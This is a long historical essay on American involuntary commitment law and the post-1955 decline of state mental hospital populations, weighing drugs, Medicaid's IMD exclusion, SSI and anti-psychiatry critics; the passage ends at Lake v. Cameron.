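# Lessard v. Schmidt and the Emptying of American State Mental Hospitals

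## State hospitals and commitment law before 1955

In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court in Milwaukee struck down Wisconsin's law for committing people to mental hospitals against their will and required safeguards close to those of a criminal trial. The decision came in the middle of deinstitutionalization, the long decline after 1955 in the number of patients living in American state mental hospitals, together with the policies behind it. The earlier system had developed over more than a century. By its end, a relative and a doctor in many states could commit a person to a state hospital indefinitely, and the state paid nearly all of the cost.

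Involuntary civil commitment means holding a person in a psychiatric hospital without consent and without a criminal conviction. A court can order it, and before 1955 some states also let hospitals hold people without a court order. Commitment has two legal justifications. Police power is the state's power to protect the public from harm. It would support holding a man whose delusions lead him to threaten to burn down his neighbor's house. *Parens patriae*, Latin for "father of the country", is the state's power to act as guardian of people who cannot care for themselves. It would support holding a woman who has stopped eating because she believes her food is poisoned, though she threatens nobody.

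The second power began as a power over property. Kittrie (1960), in *Compulsory Mental Treatment and the Requirements of "Due Process"*, traced it to the late thirteenth century, when the English Crown took the guardianship of incompetent people away from feudal lords, partly for the revenue. According to *Civil Commitment and the Mental Health Care Continuum* (2019), a history by the federal mental health agency SAMHSA, the king held the lands of people who had lost their reason for as long as the illness lasted, spent the profits on their keep, and returned the surplus when they recovered. American states extended this power from managing people's property to confining them.

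### From the "furiously mad" to the merely ill

The first American commitment laws rested on police power alone. New York's act of 1788, a law about disorderly persons reprinted in *The Care of the Insane in New York* (1916), allowed two justices of the peace to order the arrest of people "furiously mad" or otherwise too disordered to be safe at large, and to keep them locked up and, if necessary, chained. Massachusetts copied it almost word for word in 1797, as Curran (1953) notes in *Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill*, and put it in a statute on rogues, vagabonds and common beggars. Maine still used the "furiously mad" test in 1841, according to *Isaac Ray, Malpractice Defendant*, and justices of the peace there chose between the jail and the asylum.

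Families were responsible for relatives who were insane but harmless. Those without families wandered or went to the almshouse with other paupers. The reformer Dorothea Dix toured almshouses and prisons, and in her *Memorial to Legislature of Massachusetts* (1843) she faulted the men who ran them more for lack of skill than for cruelty. She pointed out that wardens had no legal right to refuse the insane, though prisons were "not constructed in view of being converted into county hospitals".

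States responded by building asylums, beginning with Worcester in Massachusetts in 1833. Asylums changed commitment law because they could hold quiet people for years, not just violent people for a few nights as jails did. In early practice, according to SAMHSA, a family member proposed the admission, a physician certified it for an indefinite period, and the test, where one was written down, was whether the person needed treatment or would benefit from it.

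The courts first set out a legal theory for this practice in *Matter of Josiah Oakes*, which the Massachusetts high court heard in January 1845. *Authority To Restrain The Insane* (1846), a report in the *American Journal of Insanity*, describes the case. Oakes, who was sixty-seven, had become engaged to a young woman within days of his wife's death. Members of his family tried to stop the marriage by having her prosecuted for lewdness, and his sons then placed him in the McLean asylum. He petitioned for habeas corpus, which requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention. Many acquaintances called him shrewd and industrious and had noticed nothing wrong, but the asylum's doctor thought he was insane. The court put the burden of proof on Oakes.

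Chief Justice Shaw justified confinement by necessity. He reasoned that people in a hotel need no statute to hold down a stranger who becomes delirious with fever. The same "great law of humanity" permits the confinement of insane people who would be dangerous to themselves or others, whether at home or in an asylum, but only for as long as the need lasts. Shaw also told courts to ask whether restraint would help restore the patient. According to the printed summary of the case, a person need not have committed any actual violence to be confined.

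Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether Shaw endorsed commitment for treatment. Curran read the case as an early endorsement, while Kittrie replied that it contains no clear statement of that view. The wording favors Kittrie, since Shaw made the power to commit depend on danger. But the reported evidence against Oakes amounted to "irregularities" in his conduct and conversation, and a danger test that such evidence can satisfy protects few people from commitment. Oakes never accepted the result, and in 1850 he published a pamphlet, *Matters of Josiah Oakes, sen'r*, alleging four years of wrongful imprisonment.

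### Elizabeth Packard and the jury laws

Illinois had given a jury trial to anyone accused of insanity since 1823 (Wheeler 2021, *Illinois Supreme Court history*). In 1851 the legislature made an exception for married women and minors. If the superintendent of the state asylum at Jacksonville judged them insane, the asylum could admit them at the request of a husband or guardian "without the evidence of insanity required in other cases".

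Elizabeth Packard, the wife of a Calvinist minister, had disputed his doctrine in a Bible class. In June 1860 two members of his church, with the sheriff present, carried her out of her house, as she told the Illinois legislature in an 1867 speech, *They Claim That I am Insane*. She spent three years in the asylum at Jacksonville, most of them on the ward for the most dangerous patients. The superintendent moved her there after she gave him a written reproof for abusing other patients. When she was released, her husband locked her in a room at home and prepared to send her to another asylum. She slipped a letter through a crack in the window, and her friends obtained a writ of habeas corpus. In January 1864 a jury found her sane after deliberating for seven minutes.

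Packard's account is partisan, and Curran, who did not admire her, notes that she had been an asylum patient before and had once believed she was the Third Person of the Trinity. This hardly matters legally, because the 1851 statute required no trial in her case, whether or not she was sane. In 1867 the legislature passed a law popularly called "Mrs. Packard's Personal Liberty Law", which gave every person accused of insanity a jury trial. Wheeler credits her with influencing thirty-four bills in various states.

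These laws changed who decided on commitment and how, but not what anyone had to prove. A jury could still commit a person who was insane but harmless, so the grounds for commitment kept widening even as hearings became more formal. New York's 1874 law, for example, set far stricter procedures than before, requiring sworn certificates from two physicians and a judge's approval within five days. Yet John Ordronaux, the state's lunacy commissioner, who had recommended the revision, considered a patient's "better treatment and recovery" reason enough to send him to an asylum.

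Kittrie found that by about 1960 only eleven states still used the word "dangerous" to describe the people they could commit. Pennsylvania's act of 1951 covered any mental illness that lessened a person's customary self-control, judgment and discretion in business or social relations. Massachusetts could commit someone whose "character disorder" made him likely to violate the established conventions of the community. Kittrie remarked that commitment standards had broadened almost unnoticed, without anyone settling the principle behind the change.

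Psychiatrists wanted to remove the formalities of commitment, and they had some good arguments. *The Draft Act Governing Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill* (Appelbaum, 2000) cites an estimate that in the late 1930s police or sheriffs took 64 percent of patients to the state hospital, and that 29 percent spent some time in jail on the way. At the hearing, a sick person might sit in custody while relatives testified to his madness. Curran added that Packard's juries had committed more sane people in Illinois than any other procedure had, but his source was a 1913 article in a psychiatric journal, which was not a neutral venue. Curran concluded that competent and honest psychiatrists were enough protection.

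The federal government's model statute, the Draft Act of 1952, largely adopted the doctors' view. It allowed states to commit a person who was likely to injure himself or others, or who needed hospital care but lacked the insight or capacity to apply for it. Several states adopted it nearly whole. Appelbaum calls it the high point of paternalism in this field, but it also gave patients a right to counsel and to a hearing on request, which most states had not guaranteed. Kittrie raised what seems the hardest objection to this approach, that people with cancer or heart disease also refuse treatment that would save them, and nobody commits them. And if treatment justifies the compulsion, a hospital that provides none has lost its justification for holding the patient.

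### How a commitment worked around 1950

A relative, a friend, a public official or in some places any citizen could begin a commitment by filing a sworn petition. One or two physicians, often not psychiatrists, had to certify that the person was mentally ill and needed hospital care. Kittrie counted thirty-four states where a judge then decided after a hearing, seven where a panel of lawyers, doctors and laypeople decided, and fifteen where the hospital could hold the patient on the paperwork alone, with a hearing only if the patient asked for one. (The counts overlap because some states had several routes.) By 1953 only Texas required a jury. Seven states, including Wisconsin, allowed the court not to notify the patient of the case if the news might harm him. Curran reports that no court in Delaware had committed anyone for more than thirty years, because doctors' certificates were enough.

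The usual commitment order had no end date. A patient could petition for habeas corpus, but few did, and otherwise the hospital decided when to release them. Even the Draft Act, a reform, required only that the superintendent re-examine each patient every six months. It also let him send patients home on "convalescent status" and recall them later without going to a judge.

Most of these patients did not resist. Curran and Kittrie both warn that "involuntary" covered everyone who had not personally applied, including people too confused to object. Only about a tenth of admissions were voluntary, partly because a superintendent with a crowded hospital could turn away voluntary applicants but had to take anyone the court sent.

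Commitment often took away legal rights as well as liberty. Many states presumed a committed patient legally incompetent, which could mean losing the right to manage property, vote or marry. Judge Sprecher, who wrote the *Lessard* opinion, listed the consequences in Wisconsin, where they lasted into the 1970s. A person found mentally ill there had limited power to make contracts and to sue, and could not vote, drive or serve on juries. Nurses, dentists and lawyers could also lose their professional licenses. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the court in *Dowdell* (1897) held that a commitment order left patients in control of their own property.

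### Inside the hospitals

State and county hospitals held about 332,000 patients around 1930 and 512,501 at the end of 1950, according to Mechanic and Rochefort (1990), in *Deinstitutionalization*. New York alone had 118,529 in 1951. The hospital census, the number of patients living in these hospitals on a given day, was so large mainly because people stayed a long time. In 1950 the hospitals admitted 152,286 patients, less than a third of the number living there at the year's end. If admissions equaled departures, including deaths, that ratio would imply an average stay of more than three years. The average combines patients who went home within months with those who never left.

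Many of the long-stay patients were old. *The Historical Basis for State and Local Discretion* (Kurtz, 2026) describes how local officials moved senile paupers from county almshouses to mental hospitals when they realized that the state would pay for their care there. Before penicillin, late-stage syphilis, which damages the brain, accounted for between 10 and 20 percent of admissions at many hospitals. By the 1950s Kittrie could call the mental hospital a dumping ground for the aged, the senile and "many unwanted others", and he quoted a report that 70 percent of mental hospital patients in Texas did not need to be there. That figure came from a magazine article and deserves some caution, but the general complaint was widespread.

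Conditions in state hospitals, already bad, worsened during the Second World War. Some hospitals lost more than half their staff to the war, and one attendant might look after as many as 140 patients. Between 1942 and 1947, more than 1,500 conscientious objectors filled in on the wards. They became the hospitals' loudest critics, and *Life* magazine's exposé "Bedlam 1946" drew on their reports. Kurtz takes these details from later histories. He works for a think tank that defends state control of mental health care, so he has no obvious motive to make the state hospitals look bad. He adds that conditions improved considerably in the following years and that several states more than doubled their spending.

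The improvement started from a low base. Appelbaum reviewed the bulletin that the American Psychiatric Association published for hospital staff in the early 1950s. One hospital reported as progress that its disturbed patients now ate with full silverware. Previously they had only dessert spoons, even for steak. Other hospitals wrote about typhoid, treating psychosis with fever or ether injections, and saving money by feeding garbage to the hogs on the hospital farm, where the patients worked.

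### Why the states paid

Under the poor laws, local governments were originally responsible for the care of the insane, and they looked for the cheapest way to provide it. New York opened a state asylum at Utica in 1843 and billed the counties for their patients, but many counties preferred the poorhouse, which cost less. By 1865 about 1,400 insane people were living in poorhouses outside New York City and Brooklyn, without medical care. The state then built the Willard Asylum for chronic patients and capped the counties' charge at two dollars a week, roughly two-thirds of the real cost, as *The Care of the Insane in New York* records. Willard filled as fast as it could be expanded. New York's State Care Act of 1890 moved the whole burden to the state, and by that year every state legislature was putting public money into asylums. Counties could now avoid the expense of supporting a person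 by having him committed.

In *Praying a Grant of Land*, Dix asked Congress in 1848 to set aside federal land to support the indigent insane. Congress eventually passed such a bill, but President Franklin Pierce vetoed it in 1854, and mental health policy remained with the states for about a century. The National Mental Health Act of 1946 provided some federal money for training and community pilot programs, but the new National Institute of Mental Health made no grants intended for state hospitals.

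According to Curran, about 85 percent of hospitalized mental patients were in state hospitals around 1950, and another 9 percent were in federal hospitals for veterans. In 1960 the state hospitals still cost $927 million a year, while the federal institute's total budget was $67.5 million. Mental health care took about 6 percent of the average state's budget. A state could save money by discharging patients, but a patient who had spent twenty years on a ward usually had no income and often had no family willing to take him in.

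## Drugs, Medicaid and the first fall in patient numbers, 1955 to 1975

State and county mental hospitals held 558,922 patients at the end of 1955, the highest count on record. The number fell by about 7,000 in 1956, although the hospitals admitted a record 186,000 people that year, and it kept falling for decades. Time magazine reported the 1956 drop as the first reversal of a "seemingly inevitable rise". Doctors attributed the drop to higher state spending, which had reached $3.26 a day per patient, up from $1.06 in 1945.

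| Date | Patients in state and county mental hospitals | Fall since 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 558,922 | |
| 1965 | 475,202 | 15% |
| 1970 | 337,619 | 40% |
| October 1972 (estimate) | about 286,000 | 49% |
| 1975 | 193,436 | 65% |
| 1980 | 132,164 | 76% |
| January 2025 | 36,542 | 93% |

Mechanic and Rochefort reprint the federal counts up to 1980. The latest figure comes from NRI's survey of state mental health agencies, *Use of State Psychiatric Hospitals, 2025* (2025). *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* (Pollack, Frank and Glied, 2026) dates that figure to January 1, 2025.

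If the census fell in a straight line between the 1970 and 1975 counts, the hospitals had already lost about 273,000 patients by October 1972, when the court decided *Lessard*. That is three-quarters of the fall to 1975, a little under two-thirds of the fall to 1980, and slightly more than half of the fall to 2025, so the decision came too late to explain the first half of the decline. The true share is probably higher. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in *Returning the Mentally Disabled to the Community* (1977) that the census dropped 57 percent between 1963 and mid-1974, from 504,600. That leaves about 217,000 patients, some 20,000 fewer than the straight line gives for the same date, so the census must have fallen faster in the early 1970s than the straight line assumes.

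The census fell because patients left sooner, even though admissions more than doubled, from 178,003 in 1955 to 384,511 in 1970, and were still 376,156 in 1975. The average stay fell from 421 days in 1969 to 143 days in 1982. The number of state hospitals also rose at first, from about 275 in 1955 to a period high of 334 in 1973, though many of these had emptying wards.

The comparison with 2025 needs care because state hospitals in 1970 held many people they would be unlikely to admit now. NRI calculates that 39 percent of the patients that year had diagnoses that state hospitals seldom treat today. About a quarter had "organic brain syndrome", an old label that covered dementia, and others had intellectual disabilities or problems with drink or drugs. Some of the beds that were later lost had in effect been places in old people's homes.

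### Chlorpromazine

*Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* recounts that before the mid-1950s, state hospitals treated psychosis with insulin shock, lobotomy and barbiturates, all with little benefit. In 1954, the Food and Drug Administration approved chlorpromazine, sold as Thorazine, the first drug that reduced psychotic symptoms without putting the patient to sleep. A second such drug, reserpine, extracted from an Indian plant, arrived at about the same time.

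The hospitals took up the drugs quickly. Colorado State Hospital began using both kinds toward the middle of 1954, and a year later it had about 740 patients on them. In the hospital's annual report, staff called the first results promising but said it was too early to evaluate them. The report also described the hospital as understaffed and overcrowded.

Chlorpromazine could lower the hospital census by calming patients. Calmer patients need less restraint, so a ward can unlock its doors and run a program of activities. When staff see patients managing ordinary tasks, they and the families become more willing to risk a discharge. Klerman (1972), in *Psychotropic hedonism vs pharmacological Calvinism*, made the claim with little qualification. He credited the drugs with "immediate, direct and important consequences", including open doors, shorter stays, less stigma and the shift from hospital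 to community programs.

The timing of the decline fits Klerman's account at first, but less well later. The census began to fall just after the drugs arrived, but it fell by only 4.2 percent between 1955 and 1960 and by 11.3 percent in the next five years. It then fell by 29 percent between 1965 and 1970 and by almost 43 percent between 1970 and 1975. A drug that hospitals had been giving since 1954 does not easily explain a steep fall that began more than a decade later. Mechanic and Rochefort suggest that hospitals in the late 1950s had patients who were well enough to leave but nowhere to send them. They also note that a few hospitals began discharging more patients before they had any of the new drugs.

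According to Mechanic and Rochefort, the sociologist William Gronfein found in the 1980s no statistical relationship between the introduction of the drugs, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the decline in patient numbers. He also found that states differed more from one another in 1956–1965 than in 1966–1975. If the drugs had been the main cause of the decline in the first decade, patient numbers should have changed in roughly the same way in states with the same drugs.

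This evidence counts against the claim that the drugs emptied the hospitals, but less strongly against the claim that they contributed. Nearly every state had the drugs within a few years, so if they lowered the census by a similar amount everywhere, comparing states would not easily reveal the effect. The drugs could also have been necessary for the decline without being sufficient. It is hard to imagine a state discharging half its patients in the early 1970s if those patients had been as disturbed as hospital patients were in 1950.

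### The community mental health centers

In a message to Congress on mental illness on February 5, 1963, President Kennedy predicted that a new program could cut the number of hospital patients by half or more within ten or twenty years. The idea came largely from the National Institute of Mental Health and its director, Robert Felix, who wanted to replace state hospitals with local clinics. Grob (1994), in *Government and Mental Health Policy*, traces how the institute bypassed a national commission's advice to keep and improve the state hospitals. By 1962 the institute was calling for mental hospitals to disappear within twenty-five years. A federal task force that Felix guided proposed 500 community mental health centers by 1970 and 1,500 by 1990.

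Congress passed the Community Mental Health Centers Act in the autumn of 1963, with $150 million for construction over three years. Congress had cut staff funding from the bill but restored it in 1965. Each center had to offer inpatient, outpatient and emergency care, partial hospitalization, and advice to other local organizations.

By 1980 the federal government had funded a little over 700 community mental health centers, about half the number that planners thought the country needed. The shortfall was at least partly due to spending on the Vietnam War. The program had other problems too, and the shortage of centers may not have been the worst of them.

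Felix's institute wrote the regulations without mentioning state hospitals. Washington sent grants directly to local centers, bypassing the state agencies that were still responsible for half a million patients. The centers had no duty to take patients discharged from the nearest state hospital. At a conference in 1966, state officials complained that many centers had made no plans to accept responsibility for the seriously ill, but little came of the complaint. The centers answered to their neighborhoods, where marital trouble, delinquency and drug abuse were far more common than schizophrenia. Their staffs also preferred psychotherapy (Grob, 1995, *The Paradox of Deinstitutionalization*), which suited people with personal problems better than people who needed somewhere to live.

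The planners had also assumed that a discharged patient would go home to someone. The institute's own statisticians had figures that cast doubt on this. In 1960, almost three in four mental hospital patients had no husband or wife to go back to: 48 percent were unmarried, 12 percent were widowed, and 13 percent were divorced or separated.

Kennedy's prediction came true early, as the census fell by half within about eleven years of his message. The federal government had paid for only a fraction of the centers that were supposed to bring this about, so something else was moving patients out of the hospitals.

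### Medicaid and the IMD exclusion

In 1965 Congress created two health insurance programs, Medicare for older people and Medicaid for poor people. Medicare is wholly federal. States run their own Medicaid programs, pay for the care of people who qualify, and recover a fixed share of the cost from the federal government. For most purposes that share was at least half.

The states had paid for their mental hospitals for a century, and Congress did not want to take over that expense. An open-ended federal match would have immediately shifted much of it to the federal government, so the Medicaid law included the "institutions for mental diseases" (IMD) exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid's Institution for Mental Diseases (IMD) Exclusion* (2025) explains the rule.

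Whether a facility counts as an institution for mental diseases (IMD) depends on its overall character. A licensed psychiatric hospital counts, and so does a facility where more than half of the patients are there because of a current mental disease, whatever it is called. When a person who qualifies for Medicaid becomes a patient in an IMD, the federal government stops sharing the cost of any of that person's care, even a visit to an outside doctor for a broken wrist. Federal funding resumes if the person moves to a general hospital or an ordinary nursing home.

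Age then decides who falls under the rule. From the beginning, states could choose to cover people aged 65 and over in mental hospitals. Congress made a second exception, for patients under 21, in 1972. That left adults from 21 to 64. The exemption for facilities of 16 beds or fewer, now a familiar part of the rule, dates only from 1988, so in the years of the great decline a small psychiatric facility had no such escape. (Congress has since considered several bills to repeal the exclusion.)

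Suppose a state hospital bed costs $10,000 a year and a nursing home place costs $6,000. While the patient stays in the hospital, the state pays the whole $10,000. If the patient moves to the nursing home, Medicaid covers the $6,000, and the federal government pays half of that. The state pays the other $3,000 and saves $7,000 a year.

Only $4,000 of that is a saving to the public as a whole. The other $3,000 is a cost shifted from the state to federal taxpayers. The state therefore has an incentive to move the patient even when the public saves nothing. If the nursing home cost $18,000, the state would pay $9,000 and still save $1,000, while the public would spend $8,000 more than before. In this example, the state saves money by moving the patient at any price below $20,000, whether or not the nursing home is a good place for the patient.

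The example overstates what a state saves by discharging one patient. The hospital still has to heat the ward and pay the night nurse, so it saves far less than $10,000 until it can close the ward. State treasurers therefore had a reason to move patients by the hundred and shut whole wards. Grob observes that these fixed costs sometimes made shrinking hospitals more expensive per patient, and that employees and nearby towns fought closures. The hospital cost in the example is realistic, since GAO put the average in the early 1970s at $11,250 per patient per year.

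States could claim Medicaid money for patients over 65 who stayed in mental hospitals, so the IMD exclusion was not the main factor for older patients. In the example, a state that claimed this money would pay $5,000 for the hospital bed or $3,000 for the nursing home, and would save $2,000 by moving the patient. For a patient of 50, it would save the full $7,000. The exclusion made the incentive much stronger for younger adults, but nursing homes suited older patients. Financial incentives to discharge patients had begun before Medicaid. In 1962 the federal welfare department changed its rules so that patients on conditional discharge could receive welfare payments.

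### Into the nursing homes

Medicaid also paid for the nursing homes that patients moved to. The nursing home population rose from about 470,000 to nearly 928,000 during the 1960s, and Grob attributes most of the growth to Medicaid. The number of patients aged 65 or over in public mental hospitals fell from 153,000 in 1962 to 78,000 in 1972. The number of elderly nursing home residents with mental disorders rose from 188,000 in 1963 to 368,000 in 1969.

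People who would once have lived in mental hospitals went into other institutions instead. Grob calls this a lateral shift, and later writers call it transinstitutionalization. Counties had done the opposite decades earlier, when they moved senile paupers from almshouses into mental hospitals.

But most of the elderly people with mental disorders who entered nursing homes must have come from somewhere other than the state hospitals, usually from home or after a short stay in a general hospital. Nursing homes gained 180,000 such residents in six years, while the state hospitals lost 75,000 elderly patients in ten. In 1950 many of these new residents would have gone to a state hospital. By the late 1960s they were never admitted to one, which reduced the number of state hospital patients just as discharges did.

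In five states, GAO staff traced 266 people with mental illness and 164 with intellectual disabilities after their release. GAO also used a federal survey that counted 899,500 nursing home residents with mental disabilities in 1974, up from 607,400 in 1969. About 626,500 of the 1974 residents were "senile", the survey's term, and about 200,000 had other mental illnesses. By one federal estimate, nursing homes had become the largest single place of care for the mentally ill. They accounted for 29 percent of the country's direct spending on such care in 1974, compared with 23 percent for public mental hospitals.

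The auditors found that many of the homes had no staff who could deal with psychiatric patients and that some failed safety standards. A Nebraska home with 98 beds had 53 residents with mental illness and another 25 with intellectual disabilities, which made it in effect a small asylum, though with different funding. Hospitals had sent people to such places with no release plan, or with a plan that nobody followed up. GAO found that a nursing home was often the only alternative to the hospital. It did not examine the quality of care in either setting, so its report cannot show whether the patients were worse off than before. Grob notes that death rates often rose after hospitals moved elderly patients, which is one sign of harm.

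Nobody objected very loudly to placing frail old people in nursing homes. The residents did not frighten the neighbors, and the state, the home's owner and often the family had reason to be content.

The movement of elderly patients to nursing homes explains only part of the national decline. The elderly made up roughly 30 percent of the hospital census in 1962 and, by NRI's figures, 29 percent in 1970. Their share would have dropped sharply if only they had been leaving, so younger patients must have left at about the same rate. Some of these younger patients also went to nursing homes, where at least 79,300 of the 114,200 residents under 65 had a mental disability in 1974. But that number is small compared with the fall of more than 300,000 in the hospital census, and most of the younger patients went elsewhere.

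### Gronfein's comparison of Medicaid and the centers

*Incentives and Intentions in Mental Health Policy* (Gronfein, 1985) compared the effects of the federal community mental health centers program, which was meant to replace the state hospitals, with those of Medicaid, whose drafters had tried to leave the hospitals alone.

Gronfein compared states, which differed widely in how far their patient numbers fell. Among GAO's five states, Nebraska cut its numbers by 84 percent between 1963 and 1974, and Maryland by 38 percent. He examined whether hospitals emptied faster in states that were more involved in Medicaid, and in states where the community centers were more active. As Mechanic and Rochefort summarize the results, the decline had a significant positive correlation with Medicaid involvement, particularly with Medicaid payments to nursing homes, but no statistical relationship with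 the activity of the centers in the 1970s.

A correlation among states leaves some doubt about what caused what. A governor who had already decided to empty the hospitals would have enrolled nursing homes in Medicaid to do so, producing the same correlation. Federal money would still have made the decision possible to carry out, but it would not explain why the governor made it.

The timing strengthens Gronfein's case. He calculated that the census fell by an average of 1.75 percent a year from 1955 to 1965 and 8.6 percent a year from 1965 to 1975. The rate rose about fivefold in the decade that began with Medicaid, when the drugs were no longer new and there were still few centers. His negative finding on the centers is also easy to believe, because most of them had little contact with state hospital patients.

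### Supplemental Security Income

A 40-year-old patient with schizophrenia was usually a poor candidate for a nursing home and needed money for rent and groceries. Social Security Disability Insurance could provide some of it. The program began in 1956 for disabled workers over 50, and Congress gradually expanded it to cover people with mental disabilities. But it was little help to someone who had fallen ill at 19 and never held a job.

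Congress filled the gap in 1972 by creating Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which began paying benefits in 1974. SSI gave a monthly federal income to poor people who were old, blind or too disabled to work, whatever their employment history. It also made them eligible for Medicaid. The federal government generally did not pay SSI to residents of public institutions, so state hospital patients could receive it only after discharge. Discharging patients onto SSI shifted costs from the state to the federal government, as moving them to nursing homes did, but Washington paid all of the basic SSI benefit, compared with half of the nursing home bill.

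GAO concluded that SSI had "both helped and hindered" deinstitutionalization. It gave people the money to leave, but many moved into substandard lodgings with no services because the law set no standards for group housing. SSI also reduced payments to some people in homes that public agencies supported or ran, which penalized the better-organized alternatives. Congress removed many of these reductions in 1976.

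SSI cannot have started the decline, because more than four-fifths of the fall in patient numbers between 1955 and 1975 had already happened when its payments began in January 1974. It had its effect mainly in the later 1970s, when the number of patients fell by another 32 percent.

Pollack and colleagues emphasize that the state agency with experience in severe mental illness controlled almost none of the new money. That agency alone had been responsible for the bed, meals, medicine and some supervision that a state hospital provided, however badly. Medicaid paid doctors and nursing homes directly, SSI sent checks to individuals, and the centers dealt with the federal government.

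### The case for drugs and ideas

Many historians and psychiatrists think that explaining the fall by reimbursement rates leaves out why anyone wanted the patients to leave. *Origins of the "Third Psychiatric Revolution"* (Rochefort, 1984) sets out this argument, beginning with the Second World War. Army doctors rejected about 12 percent of the men they screened on psychiatric or neurological grounds, and many others broke down in service. These were supposedly the fittest young men in the country, so it became difficult to see mental illness as something that afflicted only a strange and hopeless few. Military psychiatrists found that early, intensive treatment could return even psychotic soldiers to health, often quickly. Exposés of state hospitals followed, and sociologists argued in a body of research that long confinement itself made patients worse.

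On this view, the drugs mattered partly because they changed opinion. They gave staff on the chronic wards some hope, and they made psychiatry look like ordinary medicine and its inmates like ordinary patients. A correlation between drug use and discharges in a given state would not capture most of that effect. Rochefort's account is persuasive about why Congress passed the 1963 Act with so little resistance. It explains less well why the census fell five times faster after 1965, since the change in opinion was well under way by then.

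*In defense of deinstitutionalization* (1979) describes wide support for discharge among psychiatrists, social reformers and civil libertarians, and treats the arrival of Medicaid and SSI as a lucky accident that helped the movement. *Psychosis Without Meaning*, a history of psychiatry after 1950, also gives ideology a large part but is less sympathetic, arguing that faith in community care had little evidence behind it. *Social Environment and Mental Illness* (2016) points out that the founders of the asylums had also believed that a person's surroundings shaped the course of the illness, and had built hospitals for that reason.

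Some evidence supported this faith. Between 1955 and 1960 a team at Vermont State Hospital prepared 269 of its most disabled long-stay patients for discharge. They had been in the hospital continuously for an average of six years, and most were single and seldom had visitors. Besides drugs, the team provided open wards, job training, halfway houses and outpatient clinics, and the same staff cared for the patients on the ward and after they moved into town. Grob reports that over the next twenty-five years about two-thirds proved able to live outside the hospital if they had adequate aftercare. Few of the patients whom other states discharged in the 1970s received the non-drug parts of this program.

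Other critics emphasize the role of law. Rael Jean Isaac and Virginia Armat, whose book received a somewhat hostile review in The American Prospect (1991), accept that drugs reduced patient numbers in the 1960s but blame public interest lawyers for the speed of the decline in the 1970s. Grob thinks the courts mostly confirmed an existing trend. The admissions figures support Grob's view up to 1975, because hospitals still admitted more people that year than in 1965, and the new commitment laws affected admissions mainly after that.

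England provides the best evidence of the effect of drugs and ideas, because it had the same drugs and many of the same ideas but no Medicaid. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1980), a minister said that the number of psychiatric inpatients in England had fallen from about 143,500 at the end of 1954 to 78,200 at the end of 1978. That is a fall of 46 percent, compared with about 72 percent in the United States between 1955 and 1978. The minister attributed the English fall mainly to a change in psychiatric practice, which had begun before 1955, toward returning patients to normal life as soon as possible. The comparison does not isolate the effect of medicine, because England had a welfare state to support discharged patients. But it suggests that American hospitals would have lost many of their patients even without Medicaid, though more slowly, and that federal money accounts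 for much of the difference in speed between the two countries.

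## Critics of psychiatry and the first court victories, 1960 to 1972

In the 1960s a small group of writers and lawyers objected to commitment itself, unlike the officials who moved patients into nursing homes. These critics believed that a state needs as good a reason to lock up a patient as to lock up anyone else, and in 1966 the lawyers began to win cases.

### Szasz and Goffman

Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who taught in Syracuse, New York, published an article in 1960 and a book in 1961, both titled *The Myth of Mental Illness*. He argued that an illness is a defect of the body, such as syphilis of the brain, that a pathologist could in principle find. When a doctor finds no such defect but calls a man ill for believing that his neighbors are plotting against him, Szasz argued, the doctor is judging the man's conduct by a social or ethical norm. Szasz called such troubles "problems in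 living". He accepted that people suffered from them but denied that this gave medicine any authority over the sufferer. He therefore considered commitment to be imprisonment without a crime and wanted to abolish it. He also wanted to abolish the insanity defense, so that disturbed people who broke the law would stand trial like everyone else.

Szasz's definition of illness is the weakest part of his argument. Doctors treated epilepsy as a disease long before they could see what went wrong in the brain, and failing to find a defect does not prove that there is none. The legal conclusion can hold without the definition, though, because Kittrie's comparison with cancer patients applies even if every psychosis turns out to be a brain disease. Szasz had much less to offer people who were too confused to find their way home.

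The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s among the more than 7,000 patients of St. Elizabeths, the federal mental hospital in Washington. His book *Asylums* (1961) classed the mental hospital with prisons and barracks as a "total institution", a place where many people live cut off from the outside world under a single administration that manages every part of their day. The hospital took away a newcomer's clothes, belongings and privacy, and the staff then read the reaction as a symptom, describing patients who protested as agitated and those who gave up as withdrawn. Goffman concluded that much of what looked like chronic illness was patients' adjustment to life on the ward.

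Goffman relied on observation rather than counts, and had no comparison group of equally ill people living outside hospitals. Schizophrenia also disables many people who have spent little time in hospitals. Still, his argument gave lawyers a way to challenge the assumption that a hospital stay is at worst harmless. In 1970 Goffman, Szasz and a law professor, George Alexander, founded an association to abolish involuntary hospitalization.

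### The new mental health bar

Two lawyers with nearly opposite aims turned these ideas into legal arguments. Morton Birnbaum, who was also a physician, proposed a "right to treatment" in a 1960 article in the American Bar Association's journal. He argued that if the state confined people in order to treat them, courts should release those it did not treat. Birnbaum wanted to frighten legislatures into paying for better hospitals.

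Bruce Ennis, whom the New York Civil Liberties Union hired in 1968, wanted fewer people in mental hospitals, even good ones. He told an interviewer in 1974 that his goal was to abolish involuntary commitment, or else to create so many procedural hurdles that states could hardly use it. In court, he asked for protections that judges already gave criminal defendants, such as a lawyer, notice and a real hearing, and he attacked the claim that psychiatrists could tell who was dangerous. Szasz wrote the introduction to Ennis's book, *Prisoners of Psychiatry* (1972), but Ennis did not ask judges to accept that mental illness was a myth, which few would have done. The right to treatment also served his goal, because a state that could not afford to treat its patients would have to release them.

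The timing was good because the Supreme Court had ruled in *In re Gault* (1967) that a child who could be sent to a reformatory has a right to counsel, even though the proceeding was classed as civil and meant to help the child. Saleem Shah, a federal official who wrote the foreword to Wexler's *Criminal Commitments and Dangerous Mental Patients* (1976), thought that this reasoning extended "logically and inevitably" to the mentally ill. Civil rights lawyers had also shown that a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, could be used to challenge a whole institution in court.

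*The "right to treatment"*, an essay in National Affairs, criticized the reformers as a mixture of professionals with a romantic faith in "the community" and activists who distrusted institutions on principle. The description fits Ennis better than Birnbaum, who wanted the institutions to work.

### Lake v. Cameron: looking for somewhere less restrictive

Catherine Lake was sixty when a policeman found her wandering in Washington in September 1962. A court committed her to St. Elizabeths. A psychiatrist testified at a later hearing that she had a senile brain disease, posed no danger to others and would not harm herself on purpose, but tended to stray. She had once left the hospital for about thirty-two hours and believed she had been gone for only a few hours. Her husband and sister wanted her at home but could not afford to pay anyone to watch her.

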